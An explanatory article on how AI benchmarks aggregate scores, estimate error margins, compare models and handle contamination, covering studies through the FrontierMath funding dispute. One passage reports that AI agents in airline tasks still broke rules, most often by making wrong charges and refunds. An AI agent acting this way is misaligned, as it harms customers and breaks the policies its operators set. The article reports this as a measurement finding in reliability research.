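A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and their difficulties are 140 and 150. A model that scores 73% on the easier one and a model that scores 50% on the harder one both have an estimated capability of 150, so they are equally capable by this measure even though they have no benchmark in common. The difficulty estimates come from the scores of other models that were tested on both benchmarks.

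The slope describes how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) both have an estimated difficulty of about 145. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI separates models in this range better. Far above or below this range, all models score near 100% or 0% on ARC-AGI, and WeirdML becomes more useful.

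Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that, as with IQ, the spacing of the scale depends on modelling assumptions. Going from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily the same amount of improvement as going from 140 to 150. This matters for claims that progress is speeding up, but not for the order of the models, which stretching the scale wouldn't change.

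The formula also gives each model a single capability score. Model B would seem weaker than Model A if tested only on the short legal questions, but stronger if tested only on drafting. To limit this problem, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, where they are most informative. It also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

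### Tasks as voters

Combining votes in an election raises the same difficulties. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and Zhang and Hardt apply it to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Mean win rate corresponds to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule in which each voter gives no points to their last choice, one to the next, and so on. In the legal benchmark, the Borda points equal the wins in the table, 7 for Model A and 6 for Model B. Mean win rate and the Borda count always produce the same order if no models tie.

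In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of this kind has a flaw. With three or more candidates, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent overall ranking, whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, X finishes above Y.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.

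Mean win rate breaks the last condition, which is why Models C and D could change the order of Models A and B. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening in HELM's real results for MMLU, with accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 in a comparison of 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude below GPT-3.5. The paper found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

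Pairwise majority, which puts X above Y if most voters do, doesn't have this problem. Model B beats Model A by two subtests to one no matter who else takes part. But majorities can go round in circles, as they did on MMLU's formal logic questions:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

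GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two votes to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 by two to one, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by two to one, so no model is the winner. Gordienko and colleagues searched through combinations of models and measures and found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages, because they use the size of the scores as well as their order. But they treat a point on one task as equal to a point on another. Zhang and Hardt note that if one task is easier to improve on, an average favours developers who concentrate on it. Several researchers have therefore proposed replacing averages with voting rules. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers a set of them. *What are the best Systems?* (2022) compared a voting rule with averaging on more than 270,000 scores and found that the two methods led to different conclusions about which systems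 were best.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle any conceivable set of votes. Real benchmark results are more orderly than that, so the theorem doesn't make every ranking arbitrary. *Beyond Arrow* describes several patterns that rule out circular rankings. In one, the models can be lined up, for example from smallest to largest, so that each measure ranks models lower the further they are from its top model in either direction. The smallest model might rank first on speed, the largest on accuracy, and one in the middle on some measure of value for money. With this pattern, pairwise majority always gives a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them all 57 subjects fitted this pattern. A benchmark's designers could run the same check before choosing a rule.

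Rules also differ in how easy they are to game. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place:

| Benchmark | Average | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 | 22 |

These are medians over all the models. Raising the score on one task from 40% to 100% can make up for small deficits on many others if the scores are averaged, but under mean win rate it counts for no more than beating every other model on that task.

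That is an advantage of mean win rate, but the calculation assumes a fixed list of competitors, so it doesn't account for the easier trick of entering weaker versions of one's own model. A benchmark that uses mean win rate should limit how many models each developer can enter, or calculate win rates against a fixed set of opponents.

### How much the choice of tasks matters

Someone has to choose a benchmark's tasks before their scores can be combined. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this choice affects the result by recalculating the average scores of about 55 models on different subsets of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different top threes.

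Most of the models were variations on one design, the transformer, so many of their scores were probably close together. Leaving out half the tasks would be less likely to swap the ranks of a weak model and a strong one. But people usually consult a leaderboard to choose between models near the top, where scores are often close too.

Dehghani and colleagues also criticise averaging because it favours all-rounders. A model that is excellent at one task and terrible at another may rank low, even if nobody who wants to use it needs the second task. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to other ways of combining tasks into a single number, and publishing the subtest scores solves the problem.

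Zhang and Hardt asked whether better design could make a benchmark's ranking more stable. They measured diversity, which is how much the ranking of models differs from task to task. Diversity is 0 if all tasks give the same ranking and 1 if the rankings have nothing in common. They then measured how much changes that shouldn't matter can alter the overall ranking.

For benchmarks that average scores, the change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. In the legal benchmark, Model B leads by 20 points on review and 10 on drafting, and Model A leads by 10 on the short questions. If more than two thirds of the correct answers for review and drafting were replaced this way, Model B's combined lead of 30 points would shrink to less than 10,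 and Model A would come first.

Zhang and Hardt used a program to search for the amounts of noise that changed each ranking the most:

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% |

Across seven such benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96. It was only 0.61 across eleven benchmarks that count wins, where the irrelevant change was adding weaker models to the comparison. The correlation may have been lower because some scores were missing and had to be estimated.

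The two go together because changing the weights can change the ranking only when the tasks disagree. The figures for the size of the effect describe the worst case, in which the program could leave as little as about 1% of a task's answers intact, almost removing the task. When it had to keep at least half of the answers in every task, only 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard changed order, though one model still moved 45% of the way through the ranking.

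When a suite covers very different abilities, its overall ranking depends heavily on the weights. A better averaging method can't remove this trade-off between breadth and a stable ranking, so the designer should explain the weights and show the ranking under other reasonable ones.

### Whether rankings are more trustworthy than scores

Moritz Hardt, Zhang's co-author, nevertheless argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings are the most reliable thing benchmarks produce. His evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers spent the 2010s competing on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they tested the same models on other images, even similar ones, the models' accuracy changed but their order mostly stayed the same. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, also largely agreed with those on ImageNet.

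The most demanding test was ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images. Its designers made it as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This is good evidence that a ranking can hold when the data changes. It may also explain why benchmarks helped the field even though researchers reused the same test sets for years, against textbook advice. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

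Hardt doesn't extend the claim to today's language models. In the ImageNet experiments, researchers controlled the training data and tested one task at a time. Language models are trained on different data, much of it secret, and one model may have had more training on tasks like those in the test. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same training for the task before testing it, which can change the ranking. A language-model leaderboard also combines many tasks, so it has the instability he and Zhang measured.

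*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. It estimated each model's general ability from its answers to individual questions, adjusting for influences such as who submitted the model and how it was tuned. The new ranking was broadly similar to the original, with a correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in that group.

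Part of this drop may come from the adjustment. If one contributor trains models unusually well, removing that contributor's influence also removes some real ability, and Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between contributors aren't random noise. Many entries were also modified copies of a few base models, so many of the top models were probably nearly equal. Still, the result suggests that such a ranking is useful for making a shortlist but not for picking the winner.

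Rankings also leave out information a buyer needs. The best of five models may still miss a third of the bad clauses, and the contract company has to know that before it lets its lawyer stop reading every page. A ranking also doesn't show whether first and second place are half a point or 20 points apart, or whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

### How much one general factor explains

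Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks in different subjects, such as maths and coding, correlated nearly as strongly as benchmarks in the same subject.

This agreement arises partly because some benchmarks include models from many years, and almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. Epoch AI warns that such benchmarks tend to show higher correlations. A test that covers only recent models may agree less with the others, and recent models are the ones that someone choosing a model now needs to compare.

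Researchers have also measured how much of the variation in scores a single factor can explain. If it explains 75% of the variance, predicting all of a model's scores from one number leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained.

Estimates of how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores a single factor explains range from about half to about 80%. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports nearly 80% for 77 base models, which are models without the later training that turns them into assistants. Three factors together explained about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75%, using Artificial Analysis results for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the figure at about half for a more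 varied set of benchmarks that includes video, computer use and a factory-building game.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different methods and Epoch AI had to fill in many missing scores with estimates from similar models. Including models of widely different sizes also makes the general factor look stronger, which Kearns's corrections for size were meant to address. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, the general factor rose strongly and consistently with model size. Most of the abilities specific to one benchmark hardly rose, though the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, did.

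The *ADELE technical blog* raises the more basic objection that this kind of analysis works only if the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. If none of the benchmarks tests negotiation, for example, no factor for negotiation can appear. Psychologists needed decades to assemble a collection of tests that broad for people. Two studies of AI benchmarks from 2023 disagreed about the number of factors, with one finding three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and the other only one.

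The best argument for publishing a single index is a strong general factor, because most reasonable weightings will then rank a much better model above a much worse one. A strong general factor also means many benchmarks partly repeat one another, so adding another of the same kind provides little new information. The remaining variation still matters when choosing between models of similar general ability, since one may be better at reviewing contracts and the other at writing code.

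It isn't clear why the general factor is so strong. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

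The evidence so far is weak, but some of it favours the contingent explanation. Epoch AI found a second factor, much smaller than the general one and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents, relative to their general ability, and worse at vision and difficult maths. The top five were all Claude models, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, which didn't make its models exceptional at maths as well.

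Hardy and colleagues similarly found that, after accounting for general ability, models trained to follow instructions did much better on IFEval, an instruction-following test, but worse on MuSR, a test of informal reasoning. The models differed in other ways too, so the training may not have caused both effects.

A better test would be to check whether scores on a benchmark for some unusual ability that developers haven't trained for still correlate with the general factor. Epoch AI suggests this but notes that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which abilities count as unusual.

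## How many tasks and repeated runs a comparison needs

Suppose one model passes 32 of the contract company's 40 tasks and another passes 30. The first may be better at reviewing contracts, or these 40 tasks may happen to suit it. The company cares about next year's contracts, so it needs to know how much the scores would change with different tasks.

### The margin of error on one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in an eval as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. If a model would pass a share p of that population, its result on one random task is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of that result, meaning its average squared distance from p, is

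p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of passes on n tasks has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the number of passes by n gives the pass rate, and divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the measured pass rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of p. Nobody knows p, so evaluators use the measured rate in its place. For a model that scores 80%, this gives:

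| Tasks | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 40 | ±12.4 points |
| 50 | ±11.1 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. The margin includes only sampling error, not other errors such as an LLM judge's mistakes.

With few tasks, even these margins are too narrow. If a model passes all 40 contracts, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that such margins are usually far too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. A standard alternative, the Wilson interval, gives 91% to 100% for the model that passed all 40. For 40 passes out of 50, it gives 67% to 89%, while the simple formula gives 69% to 91%.

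### Comparing two models task by task

Now suppose the company has 100 tasks and runs models A and B on all of them:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 68 | 12 |
| A fails | 5 | 15 |

Model A scores 80% and Model B scores 73%. If they had taken separate tests, the standard error of the 7-point gap would combine the errors of both scores:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.73 × 0.27 / 100) = 0.060

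That is a margin of about 12 points. But both models were tested on the same contracts, so some of the chance variation in their scores is shared. If the sample contains unusually easy contracts, both scores go up and the gap hardly changes.

A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference between A and B on each task. The difference is +1 on the 12 tasks that only A passes, −1 on the 5 that only B passes, and 0 on the other 83. The average is 0.07 and the variance is 0.17 − 0.07² = 0.165, so the standard error is √(0.165 / 100) = 0.041. The margin is now about 8 points. Without pairing, the company would need more than twice as many tasks to get the same margin.

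Even so, the true gap could be anywhere from −1 to +15 points. An exact version of the McNemar test, which suits small samples better, uses only the 17 tasks on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin flip, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would happen about 14% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure below 5%. A split of 13 to 4 would just meet that threshold, at 4.9%.

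The same test sets a limit on what a small benchmark can detect. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that it takes at least six disagreements, all in favour of one model, to get below 5%. Five coin flips all land the same way 6.3% of the time, and six do so 3.1% of the time. With 40 contracts, no gap smaller than 6/40, or 15 points, can pass the test. AssistantBench has 33 tasks in that study, so its limit is 18.2 points. The agents' scores all lie within 15.2 points of one another, so the test can't separate any two of them.

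When two models are compared, each usually solves some tasks the other fails, which makes a gap between their scores harder to detect. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* estimates that on 48 SWE-bench tasks, the true gap has to be 20.7 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle permissions, makes the same calculation for 45 scenarios. The smallest detectable gap is about 18.5 points if 10 results differ between two conditions, and 42.4 points if all 45 do.

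A paired comparison requires the results for each task, but many announcements give only total scores. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models have similar scores, the paired standard error of the gap is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the example, these are 4.1 and 4.0 points. So a reader who sees scores of 80% and 73% on a 100-task benchmark can assume a margin of error of about 8 points on the 7-point gap.

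Testing more pairs of models produces more differences that are due to chance. Ten models make 45 pairs, and with a 5% significance threshold, about two pairs would appear to differ even if all ten models were equally good. Someone who tests every pair should use a stricter threshold.

### Tasks that come in groups

All of these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. The company's 40 contracts contain 480 terms to check, but if a model misreads a badly scanned contract, it may get all 12 terms in that contract wrong. The 480 checks therefore provide much less information than 480 checks from separate contracts would.

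The contracts themselves may also come in groups. Suppose they come from eight suppliers, with five contracts each, and every supplier has its own template. Survey statisticians use the design effect to calculate how much such groups increase the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per group. The correlation ρ is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always the same. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 40 contracts then give only as much information as about 13 independent ones, and the margin at 80% grows from 12 points to about 21.

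Miller measured this on real evals with Anthropic's models. DROP has about 9,600 questions on 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage made its standard error three times as large, so DROP was as precise as a test with about 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same adjustment raised the standard error by only 10%.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how much the choice of tasks matters when their number stays the same. GSM-Symbolic consists of maths problems made by changing the details in templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from it and scored a small maths model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the correct score only 51% of the time.

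The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project have less in common. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Standard errors that allow for groups don't work well with only a few groups, because a few groups give too little information about how groups differ. Results from earlier models can help. In Qiu's test, ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified were enough to predict the increase in spread for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. If the contract company has 40 suppliers, it would do better to take one contract from each.

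### What repeated trials can reduce

A score varies for two reasons: a different sample of tasks might be easier or harder, and a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Running each task K times reduces only the second kind of variation:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within tasks / K) / n

Miller works through a case in which the model's success rates on different tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the average variance within tasks is 1/6. With 50 tasks, this gives:

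| Trials per task | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±13.9 points |
| 2 | ±11.3 points |
| 4 | ±9.8 points |
| Unlimited | ±8.0 points |

Running 200 different tasks once each would give a margin of 6.9 points, which is smaller than any number of trials on 50 tasks could give. But an expert may need hours to write a task, while another trial may cost only a few cents, so repeated trials are often still worthwhile. Treating four trials on each of 50 tasks as 200 independent results would be a mistake, because the formula for a single score would then give a margin of 6.9 points instead of the correct 9.8.

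Repeated trials help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. A paired comparison, which tests both models on the same tasks, removes much of the error from differences in task difficulty, because both models tend to do worse on the same tasks. It doesn't remove the random variation between a model's attempts at the same task, which Wang found is usually the larger part of the remaining error. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models typically has to be about 8 points to be significant when each model answers each problem once. Averaging many answers per problem reduces that to 2 to 4 points.

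Some evaluators try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how varied a model's word choices are, to zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that this doesn't work for coding agents. They ran three models in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, with ten runs of SWE-bench Verified for each combination. Within a combination, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the spread was no smaller at temperature zero. Small differences in how the computer rounds numbers can still lead a model to choose another word. In one case, two runs were identical until one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The agent then searched different parts of the code in each run, and fixed the bug in only one.

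A lower temperature can also change what the test measures. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures apply only to the same 500 tasks, so a different 500 might give a different result even with 36 runs.

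### Accuracy on the benchmark and on similar questions

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is the model's performance on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark could have included.

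The average score can be the same for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the margins of error differ. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model's answers vary between runs. If a model always gave the same answers, one run would measure it exactly. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the questions are a sample, so its margin is wider.

Benchmark accuracy makes sense if the questions themselves matter, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with published questions. The contract company needs generalized accuracy because it already knows what last year's contracts say.

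Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. Like the item response theory behind Epoch AI's index, it estimates the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, but here the aim is a more precise margin of error. It treats the difficulties as a random sample from a bell curve and averages an AI model's chance of answering correctly over the whole curve, including questions that aren't in the benchmark. When estimating one model's accuracy, it also uses the other models' results, since a question that 21 models got wrong is probably hard for the 22nd as well.

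Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes the results:

- On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the new method gave similar scores to a simple average but narrower margins for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the difficulty ratings from the question writers had little to do with how hard the models found the questions.
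- On BIG-Bench Hard, the method separated variation between questions from variation between attempts. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a task about reading tables and a task about logical fallacies. On the tables, success depended more on the question, while on the fallacies, the models were less consistent from one attempt to the next.
- On Global-MMLU Lite, which has questions in many languages, the method made the same separation to compare languages.

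The separation helps with planning. Adding questions would improve the table score's precision the most, while repeating trials would help more with the fallacies.

The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions. For example, if one model has seen some of the hard questions in training, one ability score for the model and one difficulty score for each question won't describe its results well. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. With two models and 40 contracts, there is little other data to draw on, and a paired comparison is simpler.

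### At least one success or success every time

Some users can try several times and keep the best result, while others need every attempt to work. Two measures cover these cases. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with a success rate of p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With a success rate of 75% and three attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42%.

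pass@k suits a programmer who can run the tests on three proposed fixes and keep one that works. It is less useful if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. For the shop's support agent, pass^k is the better measure. If three customers send the same refund request, there is only a 42% chance that the agent handles all three correctly. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this kind of work in τ-bench, where GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all of eight attempts.

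These formulas apply to one task at a time, and applying them to an average over many tasks can give badly wrong results. An agent that averages 75% might succeed three times out of four on every task, or it might always pass three quarters of the tasks and never pass the rest. In the second case, both measures are 75% for any number of attempts.

Real agents are somewhere in between. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on an average attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues measured what happened over five attempts:

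| | Formula applied to the average | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success (pass@5) | 88% | 52.9% |
| Five successes (pass^5) | 0.5% | 15.5% |

A measure such as pass^k should be estimated for each task and then averaged across tasks. Raising each task's observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If an agent passes a task in four of five trials, cubing 80% gives 51% for pass^3. But only four of the ten possible sets of three trials contain no failure, so the unbiased estimate is 40%.

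This counting method needs at least k trials per task. When k is larger than the number of trials, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimate how success rates are distributed across tasks and calculate pass^k from that distribution. With five trials per task, their method predicted results for 60 attempts much more accurately than the raw success rates did. But it couldn't make up for a lack of tasks. On a maths competition with 30 problems, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide.

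### Whether better agents are also more reliable

Princeton researchers point out in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that an agent that passes 75% of tasks is easier to work with if it always fails the same ones. If a shop's support agent always fails on refunds split between two cards, the shop can send those to a person. If it fails on a different quarter of requests each day, the shop would have to check every request.

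Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times. For a task with a success rate of p, their measure of consistency is

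consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always passes or always fails gets a consistency score of 1, one that passes half the time gets 0, and one that passes 75% of the time gets 0.25. Scores were low for all the models, including the newest. The true values are probably even lower, because using only five trials overestimates consistency. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

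Other aspects of reliability improved unevenly:

- Most models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that returned an error, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning.
- Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better. On GAIA, however, they were no better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they had actually solved.
- Newer models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

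Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and the accuracy of stated confidence into one reliability score. Over 24 months, the score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while the models' accuracy rose much more.

This slow improvement is partly a result of how the score was built. Most models already handled technical faults and changes in data formats nearly perfectly, so those parts of the score couldn't rise much. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and its 26 airline tasks are very few. The low consistency is a more convincing finding because it appears directly in the repeated trials. A shop that switches to a more accurate model should therefore measure pass^k again rather than assume it has improved too.

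### From a difference to a number of tasks

An evaluator can plan a comparison by deciding in advance which difference would matter. For two models that each attempt every task once, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the true gap between the models and d is the share of tasks on which they disagree. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% chance of finding one when the models are equally good. In the earlier example, the models were 7 points apart and disagreed on 17% of tasks. If those were the true figures, the company would need about 264 tasks instead of 100.

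Miller advises writing at least 1,000 questions for a new eval, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. The example contains an arithmetic slip in the adjustment for pairing, and the correct figure is about 727. It also assumes that the models' answers don't vary between attempts, so with single attempts the number is higher:

| True gap | Tasks needed if the models disagree on 20% | Tasks needed if they disagree on 40% |
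|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 15,700 | 31,400 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 3 points | 1,700 | 3,500 |
| 5 points | 620 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | 150 | 310 |
| 20 points | 31 | 71 |

If the tasks come in groups, these task counts must be multiplied by the design effect for the differences between the models. Averaging several trials per task lowers them. The 31 tasks in the last row are slightly too low, because the exact test needs about 40. Forty contracts are just enough to detect a 20-point gap, and only if the better model also passes everything the other one does. Anthropic nevertheless considers 20 to 50 tasks a good start for a team developing an agent, because early changes often have large effects.

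## Publishing the test or keeping it hidden

Suppose other firms ask to use the contract company's 40 tasks. The company could publish the contracts and the answer key, or keep them secret and offer to run other people's models itself. Anyone who builds a benchmark for general use has the same choice, and both options have costs:

| | Public test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Anyone can rerun it and check a score | Only the holder can rerun it |
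| Finding errors | Outsiders can find wrong answers and broken graders | Only the holder and its reviewers can look |
| Comparability | Anyone can test any model, but people use different prompts and scaffolds | The holder can test every model the same way, but decides which models to test |
| Contamination | Questions and answers can end up in training data | Less likely, though a model's developer may see the questions during testing |
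| Trust | Readers can inspect the tasks | Readers depend on the holder's competence and independence |

Errors in a hidden test can last a long time. FutureHouse could challenge the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified, because the questions in both tests were public. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, is almost entirely secret. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the errors may have been too small to affect a score, but outsiders had little chance of finding any of the errors because only 12 problems were public.

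### How test questions get into training data

Contamination is often accidental. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, and that text includes published benchmarks. A developer can filter out exact copies of the questions, but will probably miss translations, reworded versions and forum posts that discuss the answers. The solutions to SWE-bench Verified's tasks were online before the benchmark existed, because the tasks are issues that real projects had already fixed.

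A hidden test can leak when someone runs it. Many leading models run only on their developer's servers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there. The developer doesn't receive the answer key, but it could pay experts to write one. A contract can forbid this, although the evaluator can't easily check that the developer complies.

Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, shows how much a developer can collect this way. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer serving its own model can keep every prompt the site sends it. Developers whose models run on another company's servers often have to rely on public data or ask the site for 20% of the data. Many of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site. When Cohere entered three test versions of a model instead of one, the share of prompts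 it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the trained models by as much. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that training on similar prompts can double a test score while improving performance on other tasks only a little.

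This kind of practice doesn't require leaked questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt distinguish it from contamination and don't consider it malpractice, but they find that it distorts comparisons between models. A developer could train a model on thousands of other contracts, each with a list of 12 required terms, and raise its score on the company's test without seeing any of the 40 contracts. Keeping the contracts secret wouldn't prevent this if the developer knew the format.

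Only the developer can search the training data for test questions, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs. One sign is that a model can fill in a part removed from a test question. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and Claude did this with unnaturally high accuracy. It also cites an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Another sign is that a model solves nearly impossible tasks, as GPT-5.2 did on SWE-bench Verified.

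The best evidence usually comes from comparing a model's scores on questions its developer could have seen with its scores on similar questions the developer couldn't have seen. FrontierMath allows this comparison because of an arrangement that caused a dispute.

### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% in OpenAI's demonstration, when other models had scored less than 2%.

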